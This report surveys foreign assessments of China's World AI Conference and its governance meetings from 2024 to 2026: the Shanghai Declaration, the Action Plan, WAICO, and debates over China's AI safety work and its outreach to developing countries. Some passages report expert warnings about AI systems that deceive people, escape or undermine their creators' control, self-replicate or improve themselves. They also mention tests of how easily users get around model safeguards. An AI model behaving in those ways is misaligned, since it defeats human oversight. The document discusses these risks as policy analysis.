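# Foreign Assessments of China's High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance

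## What were the meetings, and who has judged them?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is China's main annual event on artificial intelligence. It has taken place in Shanghai since 2018 and combines a trade fair with expert forums. In 2024 the Chinese government added a diplomatic part, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, where ministers and heads of international organisations discuss rules for AI and access to it. Officials now combine the two names into one title for the whole event, which has caused some confusion about who attended which part.

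### From trade fair to diplomatic meeting

The conference began as industrial policy. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, traces it to the 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai's city government followed with its own measures, and its plan for 2019 to 2021 listed the conference among the "hub-type innovation platforms" for gathering resources from around the world. Early editions relied on famous speakers. In 2019, Alibaba founder Jack Ma debated Elon Musk on stage. Governance was a minor theme from the start. President Xi Jinping wrote in a letter to the first conference that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries should explore them together.

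The diplomatic turn dates from October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of the principles China wants for international rules on AI. People's Daily Online (2024), the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, described the 2024 event as "an important step to implement" that initiative. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the same phrase for the 2025 event, according to Xinhua's *China has invited high-level representatives from over 40 countries* (2025).

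The hosts are all Chinese state or state-backed bodies. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), organisers said nine ministries and agencies were working with the city. The UN Industrial Development Organization, UNIDO (2024), lists eight national bodies plus Shanghai, so the nine probably included the city. The eight national bodies are the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and industry; the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency); the internet regulator; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and the national association for science and technology. The agency that supervises state-owned companies joined in 2025, bringing the total to ten, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025).

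### 2024: Li Qiang and the Shanghai Declaration

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the event on 4 July 2024. No official of that rank had attended before, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Li suggested countries deepen cooperation on innovation, help developing countries build their own capacity, and coordinate their governance rules and technical standards. About 1,000 people attended. The ministry named three foreign guests, none of them a minister or head of government: the president of Brazil's supreme court, the head of the New Development Bank and the head of UNIDO.

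The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued the same day, sets out principles under five headings: AI development, safety, the governance system, public participation, and quality of life. Development takes up the most space in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text. The safety section begins with data security and privacy. It then commits to AI that people can review, monitor and trace, with human decision-making and supervision as the basis, and to joint work against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. It only encourages each country to set up testing by level of risk and ethical review of research, in light of its own conditions. On governance, the declaration calls for the United Nations to be the main channel and for developing countries to have a larger voice.

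### 2025: a second speech and a ministerial session

The High-Level Meeting, the diplomatic session, was a small part of the 2025 event, which ran from 26 to 28 July. The organisers described the format as "1+1+2+10+N": one opening ceremony with a main forum, one High-Level Meeting, two plenary sessions, more than ten forums at ministerial level, and an open number of smaller ones. The event also included a fair of more than 70,000 square metres with over 800 companies.

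Li spoke again. According to the official summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) published in translation, he argued that humans should control AI however the technology develops. He offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially those of the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. He also wanted a widely accepted framework of rules as soon as possible.

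Ministers and officials met later that day. Science minister Yin Hejun said the major challenges were technological monopolies and unequal access to AI. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and Shanghai's mayor also spoke. Risk prevention was on the agenda, as in 2024, though Concordia AI noted that the official account gave it little emphasis. The session produced no immediate result.

Official figures for the number of countries present in 2025 range from 30 to 73, because officials were counting different things at different times. The lowest figure comes from the city's briefing on 10 July, when 1,200 guests from more than 30 countries and regions had confirmed. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) repeated it on opening day as though it were the attendance. Shanghai Municipal Government's *2025 World AI Conference* (2025) gives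 a later figure for the whole conference of 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions, including scientists and business people as well as officials.

The figures near 40 include both countries and international organisations. The Foreign Ministry invited representatives from over 40, and the city expected nearly 40 at the High-Level Meeting (Shanghai Municipal Government, *2025 World AI Conference highlights innovation and governance*, 2025). The city later reported more than 40 at the opening (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Concordia AI counts over 30 besides China at the ministerial session, again including organisations. The number of foreign governments at that session was therefore below the total of thirty-odd delegations, and less than half of 73.

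### The Action Plan and the proposal for a new organisation

The main text of 2025 was the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The table groups the points and shows the clauses on safety, using the official English version (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025).

| Points | Subject | Safety clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Innovation and the use of AI across industries | None |
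| 4 and 7 | Computing power, data centres, energy and water use | None |
| 5 | Open-source software and shared resources | A compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| 6 | Supply of data | Protection of privacy and data security |
| 8 | Technical standards, through existing international bodies | Faster work on security and ethics standards |
| 9 | Use of AI in public services | Regular safety assessment of the systems in use |
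| 10 | AI safety governance | Risk assessment, testing, information sharing and emergency response |
| 11 | United Nations processes | Support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue, partly to advance safe AI |
| 12 | Help for developing countries | Platforms through which countries recognise each other's safety assessments |
| 13 | Exchange among companies, researchers and officials | Cooperation on ethics and safety in specific fields |

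Most of the safety measures are in Point 10. It proposes managing AI by category and tier of risk, setting up a system for testing and evaluation, and sharing information about risks and threats. It also proposes more funding for research on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and a way to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Many of these proposals follow the words "we need to explore". No point has a deadline or a budget, and none sets a level of risk at which a developer would have to stop. Observers disagree about how much such clauses are worth as evidence of intent.

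Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Official media gave it three goals: deeper cooperation on innovation, inclusive development, and coordinated governance. These repeat Li's three suggestions from 2024 almost word for word. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), Ma told the ministerial session that the body would answer "the call of the Global South" and invited all countries to help prepare it. The proposal had no timetable or draft charter, and Concordia AI judged that too few details were public to assess it.

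### What legal weight the texts have

Neither the Declaration nor the Action Plan is legally binding. In both years the Foreign Ministry said the conference itself had issued the text, and a conference can neither legislate for China nor commit other states. Accounts of who was responsible for the texts vary. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) attributes the Declaration to the city of Shanghai, while *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025), on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, attributes the Action Plan to the Foreign Ministry. Concordia AI stressed that the Action Plan was issued in WAIC's name, not directly by the central government, and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out. This is correct about the Plan's formal status, but nine of the ten hosts were national bodies and the Foreign Ministry published the full text on its own website, so the Plan plainly had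 the government's approval.

There is no sign that anyone signed the Shanghai Declaration, although Thome writes of its "signatories". The published text has no list of names, and the ministry's report of the day mentions no signing. Thome's word may come from the phrase "we agree", which the drafters use throughout without defining "we". In the last paragraph they look forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already signed.

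The same problem arises with the Action Plan. In *A new paradigm*, a commentary on China Daily's website, Liu (2025) calls it "jointly initiated by China and global partners", but the official text names no partner. The Shanghai Consensus, a warning about AI systems that deceive people and escape control, does have signatories, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other individual experts signed it at a separate dialogue in Shanghai that week.

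For comparison, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a plan on international AI cooperation in their own names in July 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). WAICO's founding agreement is an even firmer commitment because it is a treaty.

### The sequel in 2026

Representatives of 29 countries signed that agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, establishing WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in the city, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Xi gave the keynote address the next day, his first appearance at the conference, and the event also produced a Chair's Statement, according to the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*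 (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a decision published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later Guo told reporters that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The July signatures add up to 37, so either one more country signed later or the figure of 29 left out China. On 3 November a planning official had said that China was still moving WAICO towards operation, according to CRI's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026).

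### Who has judged the meetings

Assessors who heard Li's 2025 speech had more information than those who relied on documents, because the Chinese government published only an official summary. Concordia AI, whose staff attended the opening ceremony, reported that Li discussed some topics in greater depth than the summary shows.

Concordia AI is the best placed of the assessors and also the most involved. In 2025 it hosted a forum on AI safety and governance at the conference, and it wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus. These ties give it reasons to present the event kindly, but its recap is blunt in places. For example, it describes the significance of the ministerial session as unclear.

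The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, had a smaller part in the 2025 conference. It co-hosted a side workshop with Concordia AI, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua University centres on how countries could detect an AI crisis early and respond to it together. The workshop met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Carnegie's knowledge of Chinese views therefore rests partly on conversations that outsiders cannot check.

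The Jamestown Foundation, also in Washington, published Thome's history of the conference in its *China Brief* in August 2026. Thome worked from Chinese government documents, state media and the conference's own figures. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary technical standards in the United States, also judged the Action Plan from its text. In *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), ANSI read the Plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global governance. ANSI's members have a direct interest in who writes the standards.

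The Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council in Washington, the Asia Society in New York and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin are less connected to the event, and none was an official host or a co-host of the 2025 workshop. The Chinese government imposed sanctions on MERICS in March 2021.

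## Did observers think China was serious about AI safety?

Foreign observers mostly accepted that some influential people in China worried about dangerous AI. They disagreed about how widely government and companies shared this worry, partly because some looked at leaders' speeches, others at the institutions that research and test AI systems, and others at the rules developers have to obey. In 2024 and 2025, the speeches and research gave more grounds for confidence than China's rules for AI models, which were strict but mainly controlled content.

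The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2024) explained that it can cover catastrophic risks, the protection of models against hackers, and the control of politically sensitive content. Translators have to choose between the two English words. When Premier Li Qiang spoke in 2025 about balancing development with *anquan*, the Taipei Times (2025) quoted him on "security", while Concordia AI wrote "safety".

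### What leaders said in 2024 and 2025

*Chinese Premier warns* (2024), an Anadolu news agency report in The Express Tribune, led with Li's warning that no country could stay out of AI's risks. The warning is so general that it could refer to anything from online fraud to catastrophe.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, gave the 2024 meeting more credit. Concordia's analysts argued that the event's new diplomatic status had brought safety into the opening and closing ceremonies and the ministers' talks. They also found that safety and governance were the subject of 10 out of 133 forums in 2023 (about 8%) and 15 out of 107 in 2024 (about 14%).

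Concordia AI ran one of those forums. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, warned there of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. He proposed devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a "45-degree law", under which safety should advance at the same rate as capability. Concordia AI chose the speakers, so the forum is better evidence of what concerned experts thought than of official priorities.

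Matt Sheehan, a panelist at the same forum, argued for "safety in parallel", in which Chinese and American experts compare good practice before their leaders attempt an agreement. Sheehan (2026) still called the idea modest but vital in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The proposal only works if China has its own reasons to make AI safe, so Sheehan has some stake in finding that it does.

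In his August 2024 essay, he found "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' concern about extreme risks. He described the conference as the largest platform yet for that concern, but he relied on the experts' talks and did not discuss Li's speech or the Shanghai Declaration. The experts were divided. Gao Wen, the director of a major laboratory, thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) was a distant possibility. Zhou and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

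Sheehan gave more weight to a Communist Party document from later in July 2024. At the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, party leaders called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The clause follows measures on food, drugs and biosecurity, and the document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore concluded that *anquan*, the word used for safety, referred to protecting the public from large-scale threats, not to censorship. He was less sure which threats party leaders had in mind, because an official explainer covered jobs and privacy, while a later article in the *People's Daily* dealt with the safety of large models.

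By 2025 the warnings were more vivid. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January that AI needed safety measures the way a car needs brakes. But Concordia AI learned little from the official summary of Li's July speech, which it found very similar to his 2024 speech.

The most specific warning that Concordia AI reported from the main forum came from an academic, Zheng Nanning. He said that AI was beginning to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Concordia AI considered this notable because Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, in April. However, safety took up one slide of his forum talk, and his warning in July does not show what he told the Politburo.

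Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, compared AI to a pet tiger cub. He also met Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice-minister of science. Concordia AI thought he had probably raised the risk of losing control of AI with them, but the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed.

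### Who was working on the problem

Sheehan had written in 2024 that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be a strong signal. One appeared in February 2025, when leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris. Another Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), called the launch a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

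That July, CnAISDA hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session focused on safety. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests AI systems and helps write standards. Yu warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

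His warning carried weight because of that role, but CAICT has prioritized more immediate dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a later CAICT report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Serious risks that already occur in current systems come first, and loss of control ranks lower.

The plenary gave safety more prominence, but the number of sessions on it hardly changed. Concordia AI counted 16 safety and governance forums among the more than 100 at the 2025 conference, up from 15 the year before. At the trade fair, people often talked about other things. In *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke recalled overhearing arguments about how AI agents from different companies would work together, which models suited app developers, and whether humanoid robots were tools or companions.

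New technical work included the risk framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which set warning thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological misuse, deception and self-replication. The two organisations then tested 18 large models against it. Concordia AI is hardly a neutral judge of this project, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest also rated it highly in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in October 2025, noting that the Shanghai laboratory had used the British institute's testing software. They still considered China's safety work far less mature than America's.

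Observers had more reservations about CnAISDA. It had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. Its Chinese name uses the word for "network", which they thought described it better than "association". Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's call for oversight to produce a body that tested models within China, but CnAISDA was mainly a way of talking to foreigners.

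The Shanghai Consensus came from the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held from 22 to 25 July 2025. The signatories called for safety assurances from developers, commitments by countries to verifiable red lines, and more research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noted a more urgent tone than in the group's earlier statements, which had mostly warned of future dangers. The scientists wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. At its 2026 meeting in London, the group again warned of loss of control, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

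The same few people appear in much of this evidence. Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying all signed the Shanghai Consensus and help to lead CnAISDA. Xue also spoke at Concordia AI's forum in 2024, and Zhou gave its closing remarks. These people have real influence in Beijing, but because they overlap, the forum, the association and the statement are not fully independent signs of concern.

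### What the companies had to do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that works with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models, and advance frontier safety research.

CnAISDA released a revised version of the commitments at its plenary in July 2025. It added a promise to take part in international exchanges and widened the research pledge to include preventing frontier risks. It did not define those risks, and it dropped references to AI agents and to robots and other AI with a physical body. Concordia AI reported five new signatories: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They are best known for phones, telecoms equipment and cybersecurity, so their signatures did little to extend the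 pledge among developers of the most capable models. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples too generic to show what any one company did.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek backed the revised text. Concordia AI wrote that the five newcomers had joined the original 17, which would include DeepSeek, but Singer and colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Both could be right if the alliance's website still listed companies that had signed only the first version.

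Pledges of this kind had a poor record. Singer and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The Action Plan did not solve this problem, since it named no body to carry it out.

China did have binding rules, but for a different kind of *anquan*. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them with the government. According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, regulators get access to a model before release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. The tests cover banned political content, discrimination and commercial violations. The authorities had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024.

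In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published four days after the Action Plan, Alex Colville disputed the view of Sheehan, Singer and others that Chinese and Western ideas of safety were converging. He pointed to a national standard that requires developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Because 10 of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to the standard, Colville inferred that the companies understood "safety" in the pledge the same way, with political security first.

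He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models praised government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some and added remarks on national unity.

Colville's evidence shows that political control came first in the rules companies had to follow. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company can both censor its chatbot and test whether it helps people make weapons. Sheehan's reading of the Third Plenum document also suggests that officials do not always mean censorship when they speak of AI safety. But Concordia AI agreed with Colville about the binding rules more than its friendlier tone suggests. Its *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China's first national AI security standards still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

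Chinese regulators knew about the larger dangers of AI. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a framework that listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of uncontrollable AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the framework's technical measures largely failed to address these risks.

### What Xi's speech in 2026 changed

President Xi Jinping's address in July 2026 was the strongest statement yet from a Chinese leader on AI safety. According to the official English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that China put great emphasis on "safety and security" and was improving its laws and ethical principles to keep AI under control. The summary uses both "safety" and "security" rather than choosing one to translate the Chinese term.

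Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, that the full speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI. He had used the term at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Chinese officials had long said that AI should be "controllable", which could mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is harder to explain in those ways.

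Arcesati still doubted that Xi was worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks was some evidence that he was, since it could refer to flaws in the models themselves. But she cited an essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal as evidence against this. The essay took human control to include preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI, which is a broader concern than alignment.

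Her caution about "inherent" risks seems right. TC260 had already used that word in its 2024 framework for problems with data and computer systems as well as models, so Xi may have been repeating a regulator's category.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas leaders used to mention it near the end in a list with other topics. Lu linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. Now that the models were close to the frontier, China had to address other countries' fears about them if it wanted to lead. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic", and noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

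Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted tighter regulation, most likely more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. In the autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance, the developer of TikTok. Both fit her forecast, but companies can take such steps voluntarily.

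### Why Triolo and Graylin disagreed

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes accounts by Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin, who both attended the conference for the Asia Society. Triolo wrote that China's growing safety community "should now be taken seriously". Graylin found that Chinese regulators were mainly concerned with information control and that the leading laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance.

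Triolo focused on institutions. He had also attended in 2025, when foreigners were still asking where China's AI safety institute was. A year later, he thought this was the wrong question because China had spread the work across a network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, including OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work on which risks to test for and on international standards. The network also includes CnAISDA, CAICT and TC260. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had forecast that the new world AI organisation, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for safety governance. Triolo's account counts against that forecast, since it describes CnAISDA as still active when WAICO was founded.

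Graylin asked what regulators and developers did in practice. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" meant security and information control. The laboratories mostly did not prioritize the risk of losing control of AI, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Several of his contacts argued that American limits on computing power made AI less safe by leaving developers less capacity for testing. The argument may be partly true, but it also suits companies that want the limits lifted.

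The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a network of capable evaluators can grow while developers continue to do only what the content rules require. Triolo found no public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to another company's model before release, or that its test results automatically influenced regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

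The observers' choice of contacts probably also affected their assessments. Triolo spent much of his time with safety researchers and spoke on a panel about international cooperation. One researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin relied more on laboratory staff and people near the regulators. Both left most of their sources unnamed, so readers cannot tell how typical those sources were. A researcher and a regulator who both told a visitor that *anquan* was a priority could have been describing different work.

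Tests of the models partly support Graylin. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* compares Concordia AI's monitoring of 47 frontier models with work by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI on how easily users can get around safeguards. Both found that Chinese models had weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of the gap between American and Chinese models disappears when those two companies are excluded, so weak safeguards are not unique to China.

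Graylin's account of the regulators may already need updating. He predicted that proposals about loss of control would be unlikely to gain support in Beijing, and that cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to both loss of control and AI's biological risks.

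## Did observers see a bid to lead developing countries and set standards, and did it work?

Most foreign analysts who wrote about the 2025 Action Plan read it as a bid to lead developing countries, and several expected China to use that position to shape technical standards. The bid has had some success, as WAICO had 38 members about a month after its founding in July 2026. There is much less evidence that China is setting standards for other countries.

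### What China offered

Xi Jinping made the most specific promises in July 2026. He announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If all of them went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year, and many more countries are eligible. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own report, Xi also promised AI cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and other regional groups. He said China would install Mazu, its AI weather-warning system, in 30 countries.

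Li Qiang's 2025 offer had been broader and vaguer. ANSI highlighted the Action Plan's clauses on helping developing countries with clean electricity, networks, data centres and technology transfer.

Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These models were the part of China's offer that people could use immediately. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argued that without them China's overtures on governance would gain little support. Just before the 2026 conference, the company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performs close to the best American systems and costs much less to run.

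Download figures suggest wide use but vary greatly. Chatham House cited nearly one billion total downloads of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported three billion in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. Neither source gave a figure for developing countries. Free weights are also of limited use without servers to run them. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for computing power as well as access to advanced models.

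The Chinese government gets diplomatic credit for these models, but companies have their own reasons for releasing them. Laboratory leaders told Alvin Wang Graylin that they were under no government pressure to close their models, and he concluded that openness was mainly a commercial choice. But government agencies had reportedly talked to Alibaba and others about limiting foreign downloads, which Chatham House warned would reduce the models' appeal. The draft export controls that China published in October exempted technology already released as open source, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

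### The critical reading

Days after the Action Plan came out, the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* collected comments from the council's experts. Graham Brookie, who heads its technology programmes, wrote that China ultimately wanted to replace the present international order with one centred on state control. His colleague Konstantinos Komaitis thought that China used the word "sovereignty" to promote the same goal. He expected countries to divide as they chose between the Chinese and American approaches. Both judged China by its wider record, since the Action Plan mostly proposes cooperation, much of it through the UN and existing standards bodies.

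Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist at the council, explained more concretely how technology and diplomacy support each other. Huawei sells governments a ready-made system called "AI in a Box". Chinese suppliers often combine such packages with financial incentives and training that promotes Chinese ideas about governing technology. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats build coalitions of developing countries that vote with China in UN bodies. Thibaut thought the US AI Action Plan copied the packages but neglected the diplomacy.

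Iria Puyosa expected China's plan to strengthen support for state-centred governance among the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN. The plan's data proposals could suit African governments that want more control over data at home. But Puyosa noted that African and Latin American digital rights groups often criticise data rules influenced by China because they fear surveillance.

Trisha Ray recalled that China, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa had once objected to American influence over ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's domain names. She thought China might soon launch "an ICANN for AI". WAICO is not yet comparable, because ICANN coordinates a system that everyone on the internet relies on and WAICO has no technical system to run.

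Ten months later, Basu (2026) argued in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that China was moving from exporting infrastructure to rewriting global norms. In 2024, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chaired a group of 80 countries and UN bodies interested in building AI capacity. Basu expected China to use WAICO similarly, to agree on common positions before UN negotiations.

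"Pivot" probably overstates the change. The resolution predated the 2025 meeting, and Thibaut had already described China's exports and diplomacy as parts of a years-old strategy. Basu also treats the two as complementary, so it would be more accurate to say China added norms to its exports.

Basu also worried that Chinese models would censor topics such as the right to protest wherever people used them. Alex Colville's English-language tests of Chinese chatbots suggest this risk is real. Users can retrain an open-weight model, but they first have to notice what it leaves out.

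### Why the offer appealed to governments

Most developing countries lack the chips, data and specialists to build advanced models. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer that staff at the Indian publication India's World prepared with AI assistance, argued that without outside help these countries could remain permanent consumers of other countries' technology. It said Chinese models offered them affordable access to AI but would also create a new dependence.

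David Gowu, who leads the technology association TICON Africa, was more enthusiastic. In ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa Backs Global AI Cooperation Body*, he said that WAICO would give African governments technical help and a say in standards that others had so far written for them. His association promotes digital skills, so it could benefit from the training he praised.

In Indonesia, a deputy minister told the state news agency ANTARA that WAICO was a route to "equitable technology transfer". Teuku Rezasyah, an international relations scholar at Padjadjaran University, told the agency that WAICO was part of China's effort to shape AI governance as it competed with the United States. He still thought membership suited Indonesia because the country could work with several major powers at once. Another Indonesian official said that digital sovereignty required control over everything from chips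 to applications. A country with that much control would also depend less on China, which is some evidence that "sovereignty" is not simply a Chinese idea.

The best evidence of demand comes from a UN consultation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings) that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These results do not separate rich governments from poor ones, but they help explain why a Chinese speech about training and access could please officials when a speech about catastrophic risk would not.

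Chinese officials also complained that the AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India had sidelined developing countries' priorities. The complaint is less convincing for the most recent summit, in India, because India is a developing country.

Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina, agreed that China's promises of inclusion carried more weight in countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world. She doubted that China would put its promises of diversity before its own politics. Her example was Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese models. Beijing seems very unlikely to support that project.

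### Two routes to setting standards

India's World quoted Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, who called China's approach "selective shaping". In his view, China concentrates on areas where it has an advantage and does not try to redesign all of AI governance. He counts technical standards among those areas, meaning the shared specifications that let products work together or let buyers check their quality.

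China can pursue standards formally through the three bodies that the Action Plan names: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which bring together national standards bodies. ANSI explained that two Chinese committees, one for AI and one for cybersecurity, mirror joint committees of ISO and IEC. These mirror committees prepare China's position on international drafts. One Chinese institute provides the secretariat for both, which should make it easier to promote domestic standards abroad.

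China is active in these bodies. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, the state think tank CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating large models. The invitation did not itself set a standard, and ISO and IEC drafts need support from many countries. The analysts who expected China to influence these bodies did not name an AI standard that it had pushed through against opposition.

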